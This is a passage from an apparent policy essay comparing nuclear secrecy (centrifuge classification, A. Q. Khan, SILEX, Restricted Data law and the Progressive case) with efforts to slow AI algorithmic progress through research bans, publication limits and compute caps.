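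These were one contractor's guesses, and nobody tested them properly, but they are the nearest thing in the declassified record to an official estimate of the delay secrecy caused. They put it at two or three years, which is not very long.

### A secret "worth trying" to keep

American secrecy alone would have achieved little, because West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme known in the West and did not classify it. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States set out to get it classified. The United States had already stopped one sale in 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a company in occupied Germany. Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation ended, but by then they were slightly obsolete.

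In February 1960 commission officials told other parts of the government that a centrifuge plant could make enough material for about ten weapons a year and that some 20 countries could master the technology. The officials wanted Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research.

Some American officials thought this was a mistake. Arthur Hartman of the State Department expected secrecy to hold back the technology and to convince Germany's neighbours that it was building a bomb. German companies might also suspect the Americans of protecting their monopoly on reactor fuel. Hartman preferred an international enrichment plant. General Electric and Dow Chemical also wanted to develop centrifuges, and did not want classification to hinder them.

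British experts raised the more basic objection that scientists had already published enough for a country to build inefficient centrifuges, which can still make bomb material. Kistemaker had told the American team that the Germans had published their work on gas flow and cascades. But they had not released the practical know-how needed to build good machines, and that might be the part worth protecting.

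John McCone, who chaired the commission, shared many of these doubts. He told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that "it is worth trying". A colleague explained that the aim was to classify further developments, since nobody could withdraw what was already in print.

The European governments agreed more readily than the Americans had expected. West Germany announced its decision in October 1960, and the Netherlands decided early in 1961. Kleemans dates the formal classification of both programmes to 10 March 1961. The four governments never made their understanding a treaty, and West Germany later resisted making it more formal.

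The confidential negotiations leaked almost at once, and the trade magazine *Nucleonics Week* reported them that August. A German diplomat complained that if this was how Americans classified things, his government might be better off without classification. In October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about the centrifuge as a cheap new route to the bomb. Other countries now knew that four governments thought the centrifuge dangerous, which gave any country that wanted a bomb a good reason to look into it.

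The technical details were better protected. Through 1966 only about 500 or 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. A commission task force still supported this secrecy in 1967, although it admitted that a country might make significant progress from unclassified information. Secrecy was more attractive because, as an Oak Ridge chemist had reported in 1961, the chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant were very poor.

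### What A. Q. Khan's theft changed

The understanding had lasted less than 15 years when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco. He went home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying parts and machinery abroad, many of which also had ordinary industrial uses. The United States tried only half-heartedly to stop him because it wanted Pakistan's help in the Cold War. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

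This looks like a complete failure of secrecy. Every precaution by four governments came to nothing because one man had access to the drawings.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery thinks the theft helped Khan and his customers less than most people assume. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he points out that Khan took a design Urenco had already abandoned, and that his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing a particular material or dimension. Engineers call this tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and cannot easily write down.

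The stolen machine had several rotor sections joined by flexible bellows and was much harder to make than the simple single-rotor machine Pakistan had been planning. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two on average. Khan's customers had the same problems. Because these customers all used similar parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment to Libya after tracking its contents from the factory.

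Montgomery seems too generous in calling the spread of these centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. Pakistan got its enriched uranium, and North Korea moved on to a better Pakistani design that has probably enlarged its arsenal. He also says that Pakistan had too little industry and expertise to absorb the stolen design easily, but those weaknesses would have slowed the simpler machine as well. Union Carbide's analysts had put Pakistan among the countries that could not build a plant without outside advisers, technical knowledge and imported equipment, all of which Khan provided.

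His account is more convincing on what secrecy protects. Two hours with Zippe helped Kistemaker much more than a stolen drawing helped Pakistan. Kistemaker had spent a decade on isotope separation and could question the man who had built the centrifuge. Governments that want to keep a method from spreading may need to worry more about experienced people than about documents.

### Kemp's case that controls no longer work

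R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, argues that restricting the spread of nuclear methods no longer works. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges, along with once-secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Fourteen of the twenty countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

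His explanation is that the basic centrifuge has not changed, while ordinary machine tools have become much better. Many factories today can routinely make a rotor that required the best workshops of 1960. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his estimate that by 2014 a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might cost as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on one diesel generator.

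Kemp would keep the controls, which still make advanced centrifuges harder to get and can add to the troubles of a badly run programme, such as Libya's. But he thinks governments should concentrate on why countries want nuclear weapons, because they can no longer rely on blocking access to the means of making them.

Acton's estimate is much higher, at least a few hundred million dollars, even for countries that use stolen designs. But Kemp's figure is for one small plant, while Acton's includes developing the technology and using it on a meaningful scale. The difference matters less to a government than to a company or a terrorist group, since even a fairly poor country can find a few hundred million dollars for something it badly wants.

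A better objection to Kemp is that so few countries enrich uranium. Acton counted fourteen, although he notes that about 110 states can make at least some of the industrial components that nuclear facilities use. Three of the fourteen, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, relied on technology taken from Urenco, and Brazil and India may have done so too. If building a centrifuge from scratch is as easy as Kemp suggests, it is hard to see why they went to such trouble to copy one. Montgomery answers that they lacked confidence in their own engineers and wanted a shortcut, though copying turned out to be slow.

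Kemp argues that there are few nuclear powers because most countries do not want a bomb. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and went no further. They had strong economic and security ties with the United States, faced no threat that seemed to require a bomb, and would have lost a lot by building one. The small number of nuclear powers is therefore weak evidence that secrecy works, since few countries have seriously tried to build a bomb.

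Kemp's dates also suggest that secrecy may have slowed the spread somewhat. He thinks the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. The four governments reached their understanding in 1960 and 1961, so the knowledge they protected may have been hard to replace for ten or twenty years. Kemp's history is compatible with McCone's private expectation that controls would hold only for a while.

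### Why nobody knows the length of the delay

To measure what secrecy achieved, historians would need to know when each country would have succeeded without it. They know only when each country did succeed, or that it never did.

Whether stealing a design helped Pakistan depends on how long its engineers would have taken without it, which is unknown. Pakistan took six years with the stolen design. The theft delayed the program by four years if its engineers could have matched the two-year average with a simple machine of their own, but saved four years if they would have needed ten. The evidence fits both accounts, so historians choose between them by judging how good Pakistan's engineers were in 1975.

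Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because those that had the secrets differed in other ways from those that did not. The Netherlands and West Germany, for example, had excellent engineers and American protection. During the years of secrecy, most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers tightened their export rules, and machine tools improved. Some governments may never have tried enrichment because it seemed too hard. Secrecy is partly responsible for any such cases, but they leave almost no trace in the archives, and a successful secret programme may leave none either.

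### SILEX, a secret that started in a private company

The laser process SILEX is a cleaner test in one respect, because hardly anyone outside the project knew how it worked when the secrecy began. Silex Systems, a small company in Sydney, developed it in the 1990s. A laser tuned to a precise frequency excites the molecules that contain uranium-235 but few of the others, so that they can be separated. Little else about the process is public.

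The United States had tried for 27 years to develop its own laser enrichment and had spent more than $2 billion. The United States Enrichment Corporation, which the government had created and then privatised, dropped that programme in 1999. The company was already paying for work on the Australian process, and the American and Australian governments signed a treaty allowing the technology to move to the United States.

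In June 2001 the US Department of Energy applied the "born secret" idea to a foreign invention when it classified parts of SILEX as Restricted Data. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who follows government secrecy, knew of no other case in which the department had used this power on information that a private company had generated. Australia also protects the technology.

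The risk was then hard to assess publicly, because the only people who knew the details could not discuss them. The physicists who warned about tiny, undetectable plants had to argue largely from what the developers said about the size and energy use of the process. General Electric had advertised both as selling points, but it did not publish its own short assessment of the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's point that suitable lasers and expertise are scarce is a reasonable reply to the physicists, though it may become less true as industrial lasers improve.

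Acton lists questions that a proper review would have covered. Could the company keep the details secret from foreign spies for decades? If it did, would another country invent a similar process anyway? If the United States refused a licence, would Silex Systems take the technology elsewhere? And would a profitable plant encourage others to try laser enrichment? Classification can help only with the first. It cannot hide the fact that a commercial plant works, and knowing that might be enough to persuade a government to restart a laser programme it had given up on.

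The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the American Physical Society's petition for such reviews in 2013, the year after it licensed the SILEX plant. General Electric never built the plant. In 2021 Silex Systems and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, took over the venture, Global Laser Enrichment.

In 2025 the venture completed a licence application for a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, where it plans to extract more uranium-235 from waste left by an old diffusion plant. The Department of Energy gave it $28 million in January 2026, when three competitors received $900 million each.

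There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen or copied SILEX since 2001. This may be because the secrecy worked, or because the process is so difficult. Its owners have the designs, the inventors and the support of two governments, but they still do not have a commercial plant. A thief would find the process at least as difficult. Classifying SILEX also does nothing to stop the spread of other laser methods, such as the one South Korean scientists used in undeclared experiments in 2000.

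### When secrecy helped

Secrecy was most useful when it covered know-how that only a few people had. Breit could keep American fission papers out of print because a small number of editors and physicists controlled nearly all of them, and the centrifuge programme shared its details with far fewer people than the weapons programme did. But each member of a small group knows a great deal and can take that knowledge to another country, as Zippe and Khan did.

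The need for tacit skill slowed people who obtained secret information despite the secrecy rules. It mattered most where the recipients had little experience, as in Libya, and hardly slowed Kistemaker.

After a secret was out, governments could still try to slow the spread of nuclear methods by targeting scarce materials and parts. The Allies could target the heavy water Germany needed, and intelligence agencies could later target the foreign parts Khan needed. Kemp warns that this protection weakens when ordinary industry learns to make these items.

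No attempt at secrecy worked unless the leading governments or laboratories cooperated. Szilard's 1939 attempt to delay publication of fission research failed because one important group refused to wait. The understanding to keep centrifuge research secret held for longer because the United States persuaded all three European countries whose research worried it, though it had no influence over the Soviet Union, which already had centrifuges.

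AI training methods lack some of these advantages. Montgomery notes that digital technologies spread more easily than physical ones, although their users still need skill and suitable organisations. Even with Khan's drawings, Pakistani engineers needed years of work to build a working centrifuge, whereas a competent AI company that obtained a rival's training code could start testing it the same day.

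## Would limits on research slow algorithmic progress?

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Other estimates range from about two to sixty, and at sixty the cap in their treaty would stop being effective in little more than a year. No government has tried to ban research on AI methods, so nobody knows how a ban would affect the rate of progress. But there is some evidence on how much of the progress comes from new ideas and how long a company can keep an idea secret.

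### How researchers measure progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by recording how much computing each AI model took to train, how well it scores on tests, and when its developer released it. The simplest method is to pick a score and plot the models that reached it with less computing than any model before them. The slope of the line through those points gives the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach that score.

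The other method fits a formula to many models at once. A common version is

$$C = k \log_{10} F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's score, $F$ is the number of operations in its training, $k$ is the number of points a model gains from ten times the computing, and $b$ is the quality of the developer's methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computing needed for the same score falls by a factor of $10^{\Delta b/k}$.

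If ten times the computing adds 10 points and better methods add 5 points a year, the computing needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. If ten times the computing adds only 5 points, the same yearly gain means a factor of 10. A modest error in $k$ therefore changes the estimate a great deal, and researchers know $k$ only roughly because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used.

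### The estimates

The factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the computing needed halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Anson Ho, the lead author, now gives a much wider range, based on updated data, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

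In December 2025 Epoch AI published *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, in which Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues combined models' scores on many tests to put the models on a common scale. Their main estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of six a year. To find $k$, they needed models that shared methods but differed in size, and they had only 12, all from Meta's Llama series. Two other ways of estimating it in the paper give factors of 10 and 20.

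In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher used the simple method on models from 2023 to 2025. He drew a separate line for each of a dozen score levels and got estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from about 2× to 30,000×. The median was 16× and his weighted average was about 60×.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. He also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained most of the result. Their developers had used a lot of computing inefficiently, which made later models look better by comparison. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still doubted the method. Their predictions were nevertheless similar. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match a certain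 DeepSeek model with 20 times less computing, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

| Estimate | Data | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models from 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Models on Epoch's common scale | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Models from 2023–2025 | Matching an earlier model | 16 or about 60 | 2 to 200 around his own guess of 20 (80%) |
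| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | Earlier studies | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's guess is higher than his first estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Companies publish so little about post-training that nobody has measured its progress properly.

Some 2026 publications use lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5, but this mostly measures the computing needed to run a model, not to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, agree on a factor of 3 or 4. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three is about the cost of running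 models, not training them.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figures are higher mainly because he measures catch-up, or how soon someone can match an existing model with less computing power. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The Rosetta Stone paper's main estimate excludes models identified as distilled, while Scher includes them because developers use distillation in practice.

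Which rate matters for a treaty depends on whether somebody has already trained a dangerous model when the halt starts. If so, governments have to worry about how soon others can copy it cheaply, and Scher's figures are the relevant ones. If not, the slower rate at the frontier is a better guide, because distillation can make an existing capability much cheaper but doesn't by itself produce a new one.

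Test results may exaggerate progress. Developers train their models to do well on popular tests, and newer reasoning models use more computing power to answer each question, which the training figures exclude.

Parker Whitfill raises a deeper problem with Ho's 2024 model. The model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Its estimate of the rate of progress will be too high if developers with better methods tend to use less computing, and too low if they tend to use more. Ho admits that progress could be as much as nine times slower than he estimated, and calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

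The safest conclusion is Ho's, that the computing needed falls severalfold a year but nobody should trust a particular number. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, also quotes the whole range of estimates, from 3 to 60. These estimates show that a fixed cap on training would weaken, but not how soon.

### Where the gains came from

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible.

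They trained small transformers, changed one part at a time, and measured how much computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. They varied:

- the activation function, a simple calculation that each artificial neuron performs
- the way the model keeps track of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- the optimiser, and the schedule for how large its adjustments are.

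Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. All the changes together saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, brings the total to about 76 and leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

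Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They saw no such growth when they compared the modern transformer with an older version without four later improvements.

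The error that training can remove shrinks roughly as a power of the computing, $F^{-\alpha}$. If the exponent is $\alpha_L$ for LSTMs and $\alpha_T$ for transformers, the factor by which transformers save computing is proportional to

$$F^{\,1-\alpha_L/\alpha_T}$$

where $F$ is the computing the LSTM would need. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If $\alpha_L$ is three quarters of $\alpha_T$, for example, a run 10,000 times larger gets a saving 10 times larger.

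The researchers extended these curves to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimate that at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 finding that developers should spend additional computing equally on larger networks and more training text. The estimated total gain is a factor of 3,360, and those two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of progress produced a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

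The size of the gain from the transformer depends on the size of the training run, which also complicates the figure of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues took from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same study, and calculate 77 from their own curves for the training runs of 2017.

Ho and colleagues looked for an effect of scale in 2024 and judged it negligible. Ho now takes it seriously, but he points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test better data or post-training. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measurements at several scales among the data that economists lack.

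### Whether research needs large training runs

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on computing would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers could no longer get larger efficiency gains from existing methods by training larger models, and researchers would struggle to recognise new methods that work well only at large scale.

The same finding weakens the case for banning research, at least where that case rests on past progress. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are already public, so a research ban could not stop developers from getting more out of them by building larger models, but a cap could. The more the measured progress depends on scale, the more of it a cap could slow without a research ban.

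However, the treaty's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP is nearly 80 times the size of the run for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold saving. Even the largest undeclared cluster the treaty allows, 16 H100s, could finish that smaller run in about ten days. Someone evading the treaty would get nearly all the benefits of the transformer, and only methods that need still larger runs would be out of reach.

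AI companies act as though research needs a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) notes that they use most of their computing for experiments, not for training the models they release. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could copy methods from their richer rivals. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to reason would probably have seemed a waste of time.

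Ho adds that OpenAI and Google, which have enormous amounts of computing power, developed many of the most important methods. This is weaker evidence because these companies can also afford the best researchers.

Some evidence suggests that a cap on computing would leave a lot of research unaffected. DeepSeek invented two widely known methods with far less computing than OpenAI had, and Scher presents evidence that many innovations took only a few chips to develop.

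The best argument against a computing bottleneck is that much of the progress may come from better data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they should have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet the two designs are not that different. The training text changed more, as developers now filter it heavily and write part of it with other models. Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving during the past year without much growth in the computing used for training, which data explains better than scale does.

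A cap on computing might not slow work on training data very much. A research ban could slow it, but only if the ban covered that work. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft covers it, but MIRI's later draft refers only to training methods, so officials would have to decide whether choosing better text counts as a training method.

### What the companies' secrecy shows

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, which is a rough natural experiment. If secrecy worked well, rivals should take a long time to catch up.

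Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules by April 2025, when the Financial Times reported the change. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays that report, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. DeepMind acknowledged the change but replied that it still shares a lot of research. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain.

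Other companies withhold at least as much. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Companies often keep even the amount of computing they use secret. Epoch AI lists estimates of it for open Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

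Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest rivals to compare. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. If the open model needed a higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

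Those figures are probably too low. Companies do not release all their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The lag grew by about a month after DeepMind tightened its rules, but this is poor evidence that secrecy works, because the gap in training compute also grew somewhat and nobody knows how long the lag would be if DeepMind had kept publishing.

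### What the lag cannot show

The lag measures how long a rival takes to match a score, which includes training a new model as well as learning the method. Ho assumes that a new training run takes about three months. If so, a company could learn its rival's methods on the day of release and still be three months behind, so a lag of four months is consistent with ideas leaking almost at once.

A company can match a rival's score even if none of the rival's ideas leak, by collecting better data, training on the rival's answers or using more computing. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about one-eleventh as much computing to train, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Outsiders can't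 tell how much of that saving came from OpenAI's methods, Moonshot's own methods or better data.

### How methods get out

Researchers take methods with them when they change employers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. In early 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Of those who left in the latest year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

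Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that not being able to publish is "a career killer". Money, low morale and frustration with Google also contributed to departures. If the rules did drive people away, some of the people who knew the methods DeepMind kept out of journals went to its competitors as a result.

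Papers may now matter less for the newest methods. DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than the average time by which open models trail the leading models on public tests, so a competitor may catch up some other way before the paper appears. Older papers still matter because every developer builds on them, and the leading companies also follow what universities and smaller companies publish.

Rivals can also work out a method once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a capable open one, R1, four months later, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up.

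A rival can distil a model without knowing the method behind it, because distillation only requires access to the finished model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. He guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed severalfold across a broad range of skills.

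Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On AIME, a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 80 percent, its largest distilled version 73 percent and its smallest 29 percent. A company can limit distillation by keeping its best model for itself or selected customers, but not by hiding the training method.

Ho doubts that all of this lets a company overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Methods spread in both directions, so the company with more computing power benefits too. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, that company may gain more than its rival from the same method. A company's lead may therefore depend less on keeping its methods secret than on its chips.

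### Stopping progress, slowing it or slowing its spread

Neither a research ban nor a publication limit could stop AI progress on its own. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and larger runs would keep producing more capable models even if methods stopped improving. Only a research ban combined with a cap on training could come close to stopping progress.

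A ban that people obeyed could slow progress in methods a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year while efficiency grew by about 2.5. If efficiency $A$ depends on all the research done so far, $R$, as

$$A \propto R^{r}$$

then $r$ is about $0.92/0.86$, or 1.07, so efficiency has grown almost in proportion to total research. If a ban left 10 percent of the previous research effort, the upper end of Scher's guess, the total would grow by less than a tenth in the first year instead of more than doubling, and so would efficiency.

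That calculation is very rough. It counts staff but not the computing they use, its efficiency figure mostly concerns running models, and it assumes that AI systems do not take over the banned work. It also assumes that research effort causes the progress. If most of the gains come from using known methods at larger scale, a ban would slow progress much less, as long as training runs could keep growing.

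A limit on publication alone would slow progress much less than a limit on the research itself, because the leading developers would lose only what they learn from other people's papers. That loss could slow them a little. But they already withhold their own most valuable methods, so the law would mostly affect universities and companies that choose to publish. Some of the most important of those companies are Chinese, and an American law could not bind them.

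A publication limit could slow the spread of methods, but competitors could still hire a company's researchers, rediscover its methods or train on its models. Rivals already catch up quickly despite companies' secrecy, so the extra delay might be a few months, compared with the two or three years that Union Carbide's estimates implied for American centrifuge secrets. A few months could matter to a company or country that wants to stay ahead, but supporters of a halt lasting decades would have to restrict the research itself.

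## Can the US government make private research secret?

Supporters of a long halt would need to restrict research that private companies and universities pay for themselves. The US government claims this kind of power over nuclear science, where it treats some ideas as secret even if a private scientist developed them independently. A similar law for AI could be challenged under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Nobody can be sure the law would survive, partly because no appeals court has ruled on whether the nuclear law is constitutional.

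A treaty would not get around the problem. According to the lead opinion in the Supreme Court case *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the government cannot use a treaty to gain powers the Constitution denies it. If the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's and an American court then struck down the ban on publishing, the government would be breaking the treaty and could do little about it.

### How Restricted Data works

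The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the act was also the first American law to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Congress defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was information that the commission decided it could safely publish.

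Congress rewrote the law in 1954, when it wanted private companies to build reactors. The new definition explicitly added weapon design. The new law also relaxed the test for releasing information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*. Under the 1946 law, publication could not harm "the common defense and security" at all. Since 1954, it has only had to avoid "undue risk", so officials can accept some risk in return for a benefit.

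Under the ordinary secrecy rules, which presidents set by executive order, officials can usually classify only information the government owns or controls. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that Restricted Data belongs to a separate system. The born-secret reading comes from the word "all" in the definition of Restricted Data. Under this reading, all data on the listed subjects is secret until the government releases it, no matter who paid for the work, who owns the results or whether the scientist has a security clearance.

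Information leaves the category only when the Department of Energy, which took over the commission's powers, releases it. If the information mostly concerns the military use of weapons, the department and the Pentagon can jointly move it to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Information can remain classified even after somebody else publishes it, according to the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997). Officials have some reason to be slow to declassify information. The working group notes that Iraq used information about one enrichment method in its secret weapons programme many years after the United States declassified it.

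Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe it would have such an effect, the maximum is ten years. Both rules apply to anyone who has the information, "lawfully or unlawfully". A separate offence, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, doesn't require any such intent, but applies only to people such as officials, contractors and licensees. The U.S. Code also lets the government seek an injunction, a court order to stop, against a person it thinks "is about to" break the law.

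These rules punish scientists for revealing a secret, but not for discovering it. The Atomic Energy Act does forbid private citizens to make a nuclear weapon, but that ban doesn't cover discovering how to make one.

### Private inventions that became secret

The Department of Energy has used this power sparingly. In 1997 the working group reported that the department had needed to classify private research on isotope separation "only rarely". The department's policy was to leave new enrichment ideas and small experiments unclassified until there was enough evidence that the process could produce "practical" quantities, meaning at least enough for one critical mass (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction) in about a year. The group thought this policy was excellent because it let laboratories do useful research on separating isotopes, saved officials' time, and kept the department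 from lending credibility to inventors whose processes would never work.

Nobody has published a full list of those cases. Steven Aftergood at first thought the department had done it only once, with the laser enrichment process SILEX, but the Federation of American Scientists later published a correction. The director of the department's classification office remembered at least one more case, involving another laser enrichment method. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that the government had also treated some of KMS Fusion's work as classified in the early 1970s. KMS Fusion was a private company that tried to produce energy by using lasers to compress tiny pellets of fuel until their atoms fused. The physics is close enough to that of a hydrogen bomb to worry weapons officials. Siebert was speaking from memory, and he considered at least one popular account of the case inaccurate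 in many ways.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission went further and published a notice to "any person" working on isotope separation. Anyone who had demonstrated a new process was to tell the commission, which would then explain what had to stay secret. An inventor who had never dealt with the government might easily have missed the notice.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was about to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had used published articles, unclassified documents and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, thought nuclear secrecy did not work and mainly kept citizens from having informed opinions about the weapons.

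The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Robert Warren, a federal district judge, temporarily stopped publication on 9 March. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which would block publication until he decided the case.

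Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that courts presume a prior restraint, an order stopping speech before publication, to be unconstitutional. But in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had said that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. Warren thought the technical parts of Morland's article were comparable, because a nuclear war could begin without warning.

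The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed after reading the experts' statements, including one by the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that anyone outside the weapons programme knew the design Morland described. Warren also thought that collecting scattered facts could produce something new. He mentioned the scientist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

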